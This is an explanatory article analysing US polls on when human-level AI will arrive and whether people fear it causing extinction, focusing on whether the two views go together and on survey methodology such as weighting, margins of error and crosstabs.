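# Public opinion polls on when human-level AI will arrive and whether it could cause human extinction

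## What a poll must ask to link AI's arrival with fear of extinction

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do about what an average person can do. Since 2018, several national polls have asked the public whether or when AI will match or surpass people, and also how likely or worrying they think it is that AI will cause human extinction. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of wider polling on AI kept by the research group AI Impacts, included 45 surveys of the American public by January 2024, many of them about jobs, regulation and trust in technology companies.

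Pollsters usually publish the answers on AI's arrival and on extinction separately, which leaves open whether ordinary people who expect powerful AI soon also think it more likely to kill everyone. *Bundling* is the tendency of people who expect AI sooner to give higher estimates of extinction risk or to report more worry about it.

We should expect beliefs about AI's arrival and extinction to go together to some extent, because AI that never arrives cannot cause extinction. If only AI at or above the human level could kill everyone, then the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 equals the probability that such AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the probability that it then kills everyone in the time left. Someone who gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving this century therefore cannot coherently put the extinction risk above 20%, while someone who is sure of its arrival could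 put the risk at any level. An earlier arrival also leaves governments and companies less time to prepare, and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

But the chance that AI would be fatal if it came can easily outweigh the date. Suppose Ann thinks human-level AI is 90% likely this century and 5% likely to kill everyone if it comes. Her extinction risk is 4.5%. Ben thinks it is only 30% likely to come but 50% likely to be fatal, which gives a higher risk of 15%. Many people may resemble Ann, since people who expect AI soon can also be enthusiastic about what it will do for medicine or prosperity. Many others may resemble Ben and see thinking machines as both remote and dreadful. Even a strong link would not prove that expecting AI soon causes fear, since alarming news coverage could make the same people expect it sooner and fear it more.

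### Whether, when, how likely and how worrying

An *arrival expectation* is a respondent's answer to whether or when human-level or smarter AI will exist. Pollsters have more often asked whether it will exist than when. The polling firm YouGov asks how likely it is that AI will "eventually" become more intelligent than people, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans the same question in April 2023. A respondent who answers "very likely" may have 2030 in mind, or 2300. Researchers can use such answers to compare people who expect smarter-than-human AI with sceptics, but not to compare people who expect it soon with people who expect it late.

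Some pollsters do ask about dates. AI Impacts lists a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, which asked how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. GovAI defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, asked voters whether artificial general intelligence was more or less than five years away. YouGov leaves respondents to interpret "more intelligent than people". Two polls can therefore give different arrival figures because public opinion changed or because the pollsters asked about different kinds of machine.

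Questions about extinction are split in a similar way. An *extinction estimate* is a respondent's answer on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and *extinction worry* is how concerned the respondent says they are about it. Many pollsters also ask whether reducing the risk should be a policy priority. A June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey of 2,407 Americans asked about all three, and the results give very different impressions of public opinion. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. Only 8% said they worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time" in daily life about AI's negative effects, though that question covered every kind of harm. 59% agreed that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority.

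People can consistently support a policy to prevent something they don't expect and seldom think about, just as they insure their houses against fire. Support for a policy is therefore a poor measure of how likely they think the danger is or how much they worry about it.

People may also worry about extinction without thinking it likely. In an earlier YouGov poll about the end of humanity from any cause, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, while 30% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years. So at least 32% were concerned without thinking it likely in the next decade. Some of them may have had a later date in mind, and others were probably worried about something they thought unlikely but very bad. A pollster who finds that people who expect AI sooner worry more about extinction has therefore not yet shown that they think it more likely.

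### Samples, weights and margins of error

Most polls on this subject use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. Probability-based panels instead recruit from random samples of home addresses or telephone numbers. Opt-in samples rarely match the national population, so pollsters *weight* them. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answers count for more. For the survey in the worked example below, YouGov (2026) weighted 1,099 adult US citizens by gender, age, race, education, region, past votes, party and voter registration. The largest weight was almost a hundred times the smallest.

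The *margin of error* is the range within which the true answer likely falls (Kennedy and Atske, *How precise are polls really?*, 2026). A simple random sample of 1,099 people would have a margin of about ±3.0 percentage points. YouGov reports ±3.8 because weighting respondents unequally makes a sample less precise, as if it were smaller. AAPOR, the professional body for American pollsters, wrote in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) that pollsters cannot derive a statistically valid margin of sampling error from an opt-in poll, since nobody drew the sample at random. The figure they publish for such a poll is an estimate that depends on a model.

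The margin also leaves out bias. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* gives the example of a poll with a ±3 margin whose results run 10 points too high, so its figures will usually land between 7 and 13 points above the truth. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels against official figures on 28 matters such as smoking, employment and voting. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 points and the probability-based panels by 2.6. No official figure exists for how many Americans expect smarter-than-human AI, so nobody can check polls on that question the same way.

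A sample could get both percentages wrong and still get the link between them right, but this is not guaranteed. The pollster Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites six studies in which associations between answers sometimes differed between opt-in and probability samples. Careless answering is one possible cause. Respondents who tick the top option for every question will appear both to expect AI and to fear it, which creates a false link, while those who click at random will weaken any real one.

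Some poll respondents may be AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests on seven platforms, not including YouGov. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers surveyed in person. Some of the failures may have been people pasting in text, but the responses that failed shifted the average answer to one of the survey's questions. AI respondents are a bigger concern for polls from 2026 than for those from 2018.

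### Three kinds of evidence for bundling

The most direct evidence is a *within-person link*, an association between two answers from the same respondents. A pollster who asked everyone both questions can group respondents by when they expect human-level AI to arrive and compare the extinction answers in each group. The result is a *crosstab*, a table that splits the answers to one question by group or by the answers to another question. A researcher with the individual responses can also calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 (everyone holds exactly one of the two views) through 0 (no link) to +1 (everyone holds both views or neither).

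Comparisons of groups are easier to find, because pollsters routinely publish results by age, sex, education and party. If the groups that expect human-level AI soonest also feared extinction most, that would suggest a link. It would not show whether the same individuals hold both views, as an invented example shows.

Take two towns of 100 people. In Northtown 60 people expect human-level AI soon and 50 fear extinction; in Southtown the figures are 40 and 30. The town that expects AI sooner is the more fearful one, which looks like bundling. Now look at who holds which view:

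| | Expect AI soon | Of these, fear extinction | Don't expect AI soon | Of these, fear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 60 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Southtown | 40 | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Both towns | 100 | 25 | 100 | 55 |

Across the two towns, 25% of the people who expect AI soon fear extinction, compared with 55% of everyone else. People who expect AI soon are therefore less likely to fear extinction, even though fear is more common in the town where more people expect AI soon. Perhaps Northtown's newspaper prints a lot about AI, which convinces some readers that it is close and frightens others. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

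Changes over time have the same weakness. Suppose that between two polls the share expecting human-level AI soon and the share fearing extinction both rise by ten points. The people who came to expect AI soon may not be the people who came to fear extinction, and a pollster who interviews a new sample each time cannot tell. Interviewing the same people again solves this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does so in its surveys on AI. Of the 1,320 US adults it interviewed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous wave, in February and March. If such a panel were asked both questions, a researcher could see whether people who came to expect AI sooner also became more afraid. Even simple trends are scarce, though. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots.

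### What two toplines can show

A *topline* is the share of all respondents who gave each answer to one question. Readers often see two toplines from the same poll side by side and may be tempted to connect them. YouGov's survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026 is a good test of whether they can, because YouGov asked the same 1,099 people about both AI's arrival and human extinction.

In total, 54% said AI already is more intelligent than people (10%) or was very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (24%) to become so eventually. Another question found 45% very concerned (18%) or somewhat concerned (27%) that AI would cause the end of the human race. Counting "not sure" as a no, 46% did not expect smarter-than-human AI and 55% were not concerned about extinction.

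The topline results show only that somewhere between zero and 45% of people both expected smarter AI and were concerned. The share would be 45% if all of the 45% who were concerned also expected smarter AI, and zero if they were all among the 46% who did not.

The correlation between two yes/no answers depends on how far the overlap departs from what chance would produce. If the views were unrelated, the share holding both would be 0.54 × 0.45 = 0.243, or 24.3%. The formula subtracts this from the actual overlap and divides by a term that puts the result on the usual scale:

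correlation = (overlap − 0.54 × 0.45) ÷ √(0.54 × 0.46 × 0.45 × 0.55)

The term under the root is 0.0615, and its square root is 0.248. With no overlap, the correlation is −0.243 ÷ 0.248, or about −0.98. With the largest possible overlap, it is (0.45 − 0.243) ÷ 0.248, or about +0.83. It can't reach +1 because more people expected smarter AI than were concerned, so at least 9% must have expected it without being concerned.

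| | Hold both views | Expect smarter AI only | Concerned only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 0% | 54% | 45% | 1% | −0.98 |
| No link | 24.3% | 29.7% | 20.7% | 25.3% | 0 |
| Largest overlap | 45% | 9% | 0% | 46% | +0.83 |

All three rows have the same toplines. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out doesn't help much. If 20% of respondents held both views, then 37% of those who expected smarter AI were concerned, against 54% of the rest, and the correlation is −0.17. If 30% held both, the figures are 56% and 33%, and the correlation is +0.23. A modest difference in the overlap therefore changes which group is more concerned. YouGov did not publish the overlap, and the two toplines alone reveal almost nothing about whether the views go together. Sampling error matters less here, since raising both toplines by 3.8 points would increase the smallest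 possible overlap only from zero to 6.6%.

YouGov published crosstabs by group for both questions, but they show no consistent relationship between the answers. College graduates were more likely than other respondents to expect smarter AI (57% against 52%) but less likely to be concerned about extinction (43% against 46%). People aged 45 to 64 had the highest percentage of any age group on both questions, at 61% and 48%. Most of these gaps are too small to be reliable. The survey had 387 graduates, and a sample that size has a margin of error of roughly ±6 points after weighting. Larger groups would make the comparisons more reliable, but they still wouldn't show whether the people who expect smarter AI are the same people who are concerned about extinction. That would require a table splitting concern about extinction by each respondent's own arrival expectation, which YouGov's tables do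 not include.

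## The 2018 survey that asked Americans for arrival probabilities

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would outperform people at almost every kind of work within 10, 20 and 50 years. They also asked how such machines would affect humanity, and one of the answer choices mentioned extinction. The same people answered both questions, so Zhang and Dafoe could have checked whether those who expected the machines soonest also expected the worst outcomes. They published the results in January 2019 in a GovAI report, which covers these questions in the chapter *High-level machine intelligence*.

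According to the Center for the Governance of AI, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, cut the sample to 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, but the Center calls the findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

### The forecasts for 2028, 2038 and 2068

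GovAI defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for respondents as machines that beat the median person at almost all of today's economically relevant tasks. These tasks included asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent asks, but excluded jobs that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. This bar is a little higher than human-level AI, which only has to match the median person, though the survey report notes that many people would treat the two as the same.

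For each date, respondents chose one of seven probability bands on a slider, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". The authors converted each band to a single number, so an answer of 40–60% counted as 50%.

| | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| All respondents, middle half | 30–70% | 50–88% | 70–97% |
| No computing or engineering degree, median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
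| Computing or engineering degree, median | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 2017 pilot survey, median | 44% | 62% | 83% |

The 54% for 2028 is the survey's best-known number, but it is partly an artefact. Respondents could not choose 54%, because the nearest bands counted as 50% and 70%. About 13% of the sample answered "I don't know", and the authors followed their standard procedure of replacing such answers with the average of everyone else's, which was 54%. Among people who did give a probability, the median answer was the 40–60% band. Opinion was divided, with 39% of the sample putting the probability of HLMI by 2028 at 60% or more and 27% putting it below 40%.

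Respondents agreed more about 2068, with 41% more than 95% sure that HLMI would exist by then. Some answers were inconsistent, however. In the questionnaire that the Center for the Governance of AI published, 46 people gave HLMI less than a 5% chance of existing within 50 years, but only 29 gave that answer for 20 years, even though the chance can't be lower for a later deadline. A few of these people may have answered "I don't know" for the earlier date. Others probably misread the question or had stopped paying attention, since it came near the end of a long survey.

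The 195 respondents with a degree in computing or engineering were more cautious, mainly about 2068. A quarter of them gave HLMI a 50% chance or less of arriving by then, while a quarter of the other respondents gave it 70% or less. The two groups' answers still overlapped a great deal.

At the end of 2026, the forecast for 2028 is unresolved but looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2019. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers as mid-2028. But HLMI would also have to do almost every other job, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and forecasters had a median date of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at most non-physical work.

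### The public and the researchers of 2016

Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. To compare the researchers with the public, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a rising curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. The researchers' average curve reached 50% in 2061, and the public's in 2026.

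Part of this 35-year gap should come from the definitions, since the researchers' version of HLMI had to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Wording can move researchers' forecasts by more than 35 years. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date 45 years away when they asked about every task, but 122 years away when they asked some respondents about every occupation, which is logically similar. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions mattered much because the gap seemed too large for them to explain, but that argument is weak given how much wording can matter.

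Their other argument rested on a pilot survey they ran in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the pilot used the researchers' definition and the public still gave early dates. Zhang repeated this in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But the definition printed in the chapter sets a much easier target, computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", so the pilot can't show that people would give early dates for the harder one. Oddly, the pilot's respondents gave the easier target a lower chance within ten years (44%) than the 2018 sample gave HLMI (54%). This may be because workers on Mechanical Turk are not a cross-section of the country, or because few people in either survey thought hard about the definition.

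Still, Zhang and Dafoe were probably right that the public expects HLMI sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers nearly the same definition as the public had read, and the researchers' 50% date was still 2060. The format of the question can't explain the gap either. The public gave probabilities for fixed dates, and researchers who answered in that format in 2016 tended to give later forecasts than researchers who were given a probability and asked for the year. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that the public's early dates were a surprise, and suggested that the public may picture AI differently from experts or may not know what goes into developing it.

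### What people expected HLMI to do

The outcome question began "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day" and asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Of the respondents, 5% chose "extremely good", 21% "on balance good" and 21% "more or less neutral". In total, 34% expected harm, with 22% choosing "on balance bad" and 12% "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 18% said they didn't know.

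The 12% does not measure how many respondents expected extinction. The option included the word "possibly", so people who feared a permanent dictatorship or mass poverty could reasonably have picked it too. Respondents also had to choose a single outcome, so someone who saw a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of unprecedented prosperity might well have ticked "on balance good".

The researchers surveyed in 2016 instead divided 100% among the five outcomes. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the median researcher gave 5%. The public's 12% is the share of people who expected that outcome, so it isn't directly comparable to the researchers' 9%, which is an average probability. If every American had put the chance at 9%, few if any would have picked "extremely bad" as the outcome they expected.

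Zhang and Dafoe scored the public and AI researchers on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), using each researcher's probabilities to work out an average score. The public scored −0.17, slightly below neutral. The Center for the Governance of AI gives the researchers' score as 0.08, which seems too low. According to the chapter, researchers gave "extremely good" 27% on average and "extremely bad" 9%, which alone contribute 2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36. For the total to be 0.08, researchers would have had to put 28 percentage points more on "on balance bad" than on "on balance good", but their medians were 10% for bad and 25% for good. In their later paper on researchers, Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 score as 0.52. The public was more pessimistic on either figure, but the gap is probably closer to 0.7 than to 0.25.

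### What the word "suppose" does to a link

The question told people to suppose that HLMI could be built, so doubts about its arrival should not have affected their answers. Even someone who thought HLMI impossible could say it would be a disaster. A later survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

This matters because doubting that HLMI will arrive lowers a person's estimate of the overall extinction risk by arithmetic alone. If everyone agreed that HLMI, once built, had a 10% chance of causing extinction, a pollster who asked for the overall risk would still find strong bundling. A pollster who asked people to suppose that HLMI arrives would find none, because everyone would answer 10%.

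The two kinds of question can even give opposite results:

| | Chance HLMI arrives this century | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects HLMI | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |
| Doubts HLMI | 30% | 12% | 3.6% |

The person who expects HLMI thinks it less dangerous but still has more reason to worry about extinction this century. If the 2018 data showed that people who expected HLMI sooner also expected worse outcomes, that would be a stronger finding than the same pattern in answers about overall risk, which arithmetic alone could produce. If the data showed no link, people who expected HLMI sooner could still see a greater overall risk.

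Expectations about timing could still have affected the answers. "One day" leaves the date open, and respondents presumably pictured HLMI arriving about when they had just said it would. Someone who imagined it arriving in 2025 may have expected a worse outcome than if they had imagined 2100, because there would be less time to prepare.

### The correlations the authors reported

Zhang and Dafoe reported a correlation of 0.69 between the outcome people expected from HLMI and their support for developing it, and one of 0.61 between support for developing AI in general and support for developing HLMI. Both are high for survey answers and would be unlikely if most respondents had been clicking at random. But neither is surprising, because people who think a technology will be good for humanity usually want it built, and people who like AI mostly like the idea of more capable AI, even if average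 support for HLMI was a little lower.

Neither correlation involves the arrival forecasts. The chapter reports no association between when people expected HLMI and what they expected it to do, and the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix of further results splits the forecasts only by demographic group. Zhang's later work on public opinion covered other subjects. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe used the same 2,000 interviews to study which problems people wanted governments and companies to manage and whom they trusted to do it. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) used the survey to describe what Americans count as AI and which of them support it. A later experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), was about timelines and jobs. Nobody appears to have published the correlation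 between arrival forecasts and expected outcomes, although the data and code have been in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse, since 2019.

The published figures don't show how many respondents both expected HLMI soon and thought it would be extremely bad. Of the respondents, 39% gave HLMI at least a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 and 12% chose "extremely bad", so the share who did both could be anything from zero to 12%. The group results don't establish that technical people see HLMI as both further off and less dangerous, because the findings on timing and support come from different groups. The 195 respondents with computing degrees expected HLMI somewhat later. Among the 735 with computing or programming experience, 45% supported developing it, compared with 23% of those without. Once the authors accounted for experience, having a degree made almost no difference to support.

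Anyone with the data could settle the matter by comparing the arrival forecasts of the 231 people who chose "extremely bad" with those of the roughly 1,400 who chose another outcome. Given how widely the forecasts varied, a gap of about five percentage points between the two groups' average probabilities for 2028 should be detectable.

Earlier in the survey, 573 of the respondents used the same seven bands to estimate the chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years. Their average was 45%, tied for the lowest of the 15 global risks listed. These answers can also be used to test for the arithmetic link, because the question covers the same decade as the first HLMI forecast and doesn't tell people to suppose that HLMI exists. But it asks about serious harm to at least a tenth of the world's population, which is far short of extinction and which AI could cause without reaching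 HLMI.

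## YouGov's repeated questions on machine intelligence and the end of humanity

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans once, four years before ChatGPT's release. Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will surpass people and how worried they are that it will end humanity, so its surveys can show how both answers have changed.

YouGov's arrival question is "How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually become ..." Respondents can answer "it already is", choose one of four options from "very likely" to "not likely at all", or say they are not sure. The extinction question is "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that artificial intelligence ..." The answers range from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" and also include "not sure".

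YouGov asks whether AI will become smarter than people, but not when. Other answers in YouGov's *AI* (2026), the survey of 31 March to 2 April, suggest that many people who say "likely" are not thinking of the next few years. YouGov gave respondents tasks from a list of 22 and asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. Averaged across tasks, 19% thought AI was already better than professionals and 23% thought it would be in ten years. The ten-year figure was highest for translation, at 45%, compared with 28% for scientific research and 14% for running a business. Yet 54% said AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people. Either many of them had a later date in mind, or they don't think that being more intelligent means being better at a job.

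The 10% who answered "it already is" believe that today's AI is smarter than people, and may find it reassuring that it hasn't killed everyone. They are usually counted together with those who expect smarter AI in the future, which could hide a difference in how worried the two groups are.

The extinction question is also ambiguous. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that YouGov doesn't make clear whether people should consider how likely they think extinction is when saying how concerned they are. People who do consider it should be less concerned if they doubt that AI will ever surpass humans. People who simply report how dreadful they find the idea could be very concerned whatever they expect of AI. The more respondents answer in this second way, the weaker the link YouGov would find between expecting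 AI to surpass humans and being concerned about extinction, even if that expectation strongly affected how likely people thought extinction was.

### The two polls of April 2023

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults three questions. It asked the intelligence question first, then whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and finally how concerned they were about extinction. In the pause question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". 46% were concerned about extinction, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

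Some readers objected to the design, since people who have just considered whether AI will outsmart them, and then read about profound risks to humanity, may well report more fear than they otherwise would. YouGov responded with a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the intelligence question and placed the pause question after the extinction question. The poll began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about AI alongside eight other threats, such as nuclear weapons and asteroids, and let respondents answer that it was "impossible" for AI to end the human race. The 10% who chose this answer skipped the question about concern.

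Again, 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The follow-up had a margin of error of about three points, so the original questions probably hadn't inflated concern by much more than that compared with the new ones.

Question order may still have an effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and the changes could have cancelled out. Removing the warning about profound risks should have lowered concern, while asking first about the end of humanity may have raised it. YouGov also changed the population slightly, from adults to adult citizens. Randomly assigning people in one poll to different question orders would have been a cleaner test.

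YouGov tested the wording of the pause question in an experiment. Support was 57% with no mention of the letter, 61% with the original wording and 60% with arguments from both sides, so the wording made little difference. But the original wording had produced 69% support a few days earlier. About a third of the follow-up sample saw that wording, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points, so the eight-point drop is probably real. Something other than the wording had changed the answers, perhaps the question's new position in the questionnaire or fading news coverage of the letter. The same changes probably also affected concern about extinction.

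The follow-up also can't test for bundling, because nobody in it answered the intelligence question. The total didn't change, but asking about intelligence first could still have affected the link between the two answers. Suppose 60% of people expect smarter AI, and 46% of both believers and sceptics would worry about extinction if asked only about that. Asking about intelligence first might remind believers how powerful AI could become, raising their figure to 50%, and remind sceptics of their doubts, lowering theirs to 40%. The question order would then have created bundling, but the total would still be 46%, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46.

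One comparison YouGov published from the follow-up comes closer to a within-person link. AI ending humanity concerned 37% of people who never used AI tools and 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (69% and 70%), so frequent users weren't just more worried about everything. Perhaps they had seen what AI could do and took its future more seriously. But age could explain much of the gap, because younger people use AI more and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about this (60% against 30%).

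A later survey found a similar pattern for knowledge. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports that 36% of Americans were concerned in late 2024, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Again, these people were probably younger than average. In March 2024, according to YouGov, 20% of adults under 30 said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 7% of older adults. People who know about AI or use it also don't necessarily expect it to overtake humans.

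### Whether expectations and worry rose and fell together

YouGov has published figures on concern about AI causing human extinction from at least eight surveys up to April 2026. In the table, "smarter AI" is the share who said AI is already more intelligent than people or is very or somewhat likely to become so. "Concerned" is the share who were very or somewhat concerned about extinction, and a dash means only the concern figure is available.

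| Survey | Sample | Smarter AI | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | probably 63% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | not asked | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | – | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 58% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 60% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | – | 43% |
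| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 54% | 45% |

The 63% for April 2023 assumes that 27% answered "very likely", 30% "somewhat likely" and 6% "it already is", which is the most likely reading of YouGov's figures. The table does not include a separate YouGov survey, mentioned in Our World in Data's *Data update*, that asks twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

Concern fell from 46% to 36% in the twenty months after April 2023 and had almost returned to its starting point by April 2026. Whether Americans have become more afraid of extinction therefore depends on the starting date. YouGov (2025) correctly reported in June 2025 that concern had risen from 37% to 43% since March, but it had also been 43% in November 2023.

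The margin of error on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either poll. For the 2025 and 2026 surveys, which had margins of 4.0 and 3.8 points, it is √(4.0² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points. By that standard, the fall in concern up to late 2024 and the later rise are both too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain most of the changes between consecutive surveys.

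In YouGov's polls, expectations of smarter AI and concern about extinction did not rise and fall together, though they should have if people worried more because they had come to expect smarter AI. Between March 2024 and March 2025, expectations rose by two points and concern fell by two, both well within the margin of error. Over the following year, expectations fell by six points and concern rose by eight. The rise in concern clearly exceeds the 5.5-point margin, but the fall in expectations only just does, and rounding alone could account for the excess.

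The share saying AI was "not likely at all" to become smarter than people also rose from 9% to 14% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the share saying it already was smarter fell from 13% to 10%. These changes are odd because AI improved quickly during that year. More people may have been seeing its mistakes first-hand, since the share using AI tools at least weekly had grown from 28% to 37%.

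Across the three surveys from 2024 to 2026, the correlation between the two percentages is almost −1, but three points can line up by chance. Including the probable figure for April 2023, when both expectations and concern were at their highest, brings the correlation to about zero. The series therefore does not support the idea that expectations drive worry over time, and it is too short to show that they move in opposite directions.

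Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents who expected smarter AI fell from 60% to 54%, while the share concerned about extinction rose from 37% to 45%. Individuals who held one of these views could still have been more likely to hold the other. In a hypothetical breakdown that matches the published totals, 30 of the 60 people in every hundred who expected smarter AI in 2025 could have been concerned about extinction, compared with 7 of the other 40. In 2026, it could have been 35 of 54, compared with 10 of the other 46. People who expected smarter AI would then have been far more likely to be concerned than the rest in both years.

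Concern about extinction tracked much more closely with opinion on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, which YouGov also asks about regularly. The share answering "negative" was 42% in March 2024, 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025 and 46% in April 2026. Concern about extinction in the same surveys was 39%, 36%, 37%, 43% and 45%, a correlation of about 0.9. Five surveys are very few, and something else that changed over the period might explain the similarity, but it is consistent with people answering the extinction question partly from their general attitude to AI. However, the share who picked "scared" from a list of feelings about AI barely changed, at 22%, 22% and 23% in the surveys of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

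Differences between the questionnaires make the trend less certain. In the published version of the March 2024 survey, the extinction question comes straight after the one on intelligence. In 2025, a question about lost jobs and a list of fifteen possible harms, from deepfakes to weapons, came between them. By 2026 YouGov had added questions on conscious AI and legal liability, and the question just before the extinction one was whether to trust military leaders or AI with decisions on deadly force. These changes might explain some of the rise in concern. The true order is hard to establish because the published results omit 62 questions from the 2024 survey, 103 from 2025 and 55 from 2026.

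YouGov's article on the March 2024 survey combined the two answers. According to the article, many Americans expect AI to surpass them and to be "intelligent enough to wipe out humanity, even". YouGov had not asked respondents whether AI would be intelligent enough to do that. Since 58% expected AI to become smarter than people and 39% were concerned about it ending humanity, the share who held both views could have been anything from zero to 39%.

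### Which groups expect smarter AI and which fear extinction

YouGov broke down the answers to both questions by group in its March 2025 and April 2026 surveys. Each percentage below is the total for the same answers as before.

| Group | Smarter AI, 2025 | Concerned, 2025 | Smarter AI, 2026 | Concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 36% | 55% | 45% |
| Women | 55% | 37% | 53% | 46% |
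| Aged 18–29 | 60% | 27% | 51% | 43% |
| Aged 30–44 | 65% | 42% | 51% | 43% |
| Aged 45–64 | 58% | 41% | 61% | 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 35% | 49% | 44% |
| No college degree | – | – | 52% | 46% |
| College degree | – | – | 57% | 43% |
| Democrats | 62% | 38% | 59% | 52% |
| Independents | 58% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| Republicans | 60% | 35% | 53% | 48% |

In 2026, Democrats were the most likely to expect AI to become smarter than people and the most concerned about extinction, followed on both questions by Republicans and then independents. Party was the only breakdown in which the groups ranked in the same order on both questions. The oldest age group was the least likely to expect smarter AI but the second most concerned about extinction. Men were slightly more likely than women to expect smarter AI and slightly less likely to be concerned, and graduates differed from non-graduates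 in the same way.

The parties rank in the same order on both questions only when unsure respondents are counted. Among independents, 23% had no view on whether AI would surpass people and 22% had none on extinction. Among respondents who gave a view, about 72% of Democrats, 68% of independents and 62% of Republicans expected AI to become smarter than people. On extinction, 59% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 58% of Republicans were concerned. Leaving out unsure respondents therefore moves independents from last to second on expectations but keeps them last on concern.

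The same adjustment changes the comparison by education. Among people with an opinion, graduates and non-graduates were almost equally likely to expect smarter AI (67% and 66%), but only 47% of graduates were concerned, compared with 59% of non-graduates. Graduates evidently worried less for some reason other than doubting that smarter AI would arrive. They were also more optimistic about AI in general, with 42% expecting it to have a positive effect on society, against 25% of people without a degree.

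Most of the gaps in the 2026 table are within the margin of error, which is around 9 points between parties and 10 or 11 between most age groups. The 14-point difference in concern between Democrats and independents is large enough to take seriously, and the 12-point difference in expectations between people aged 45–64 and those over 65 is just large enough. But with so many pairs to compare, one or two would look significant by chance.

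The 2025 survey's results by sex are better evidence. Men were 11 points more likely than women to expect smarter AI, a gap larger than the margin of error of about 8 points, yet both were equally concerned about extinction. A year later, the share expecting smarter AI had fallen by 11 points among men and only two among women, but concern had risen by nine points among both. Men's growing doubt that AI would become smarter apparently didn't make them less worried than women.

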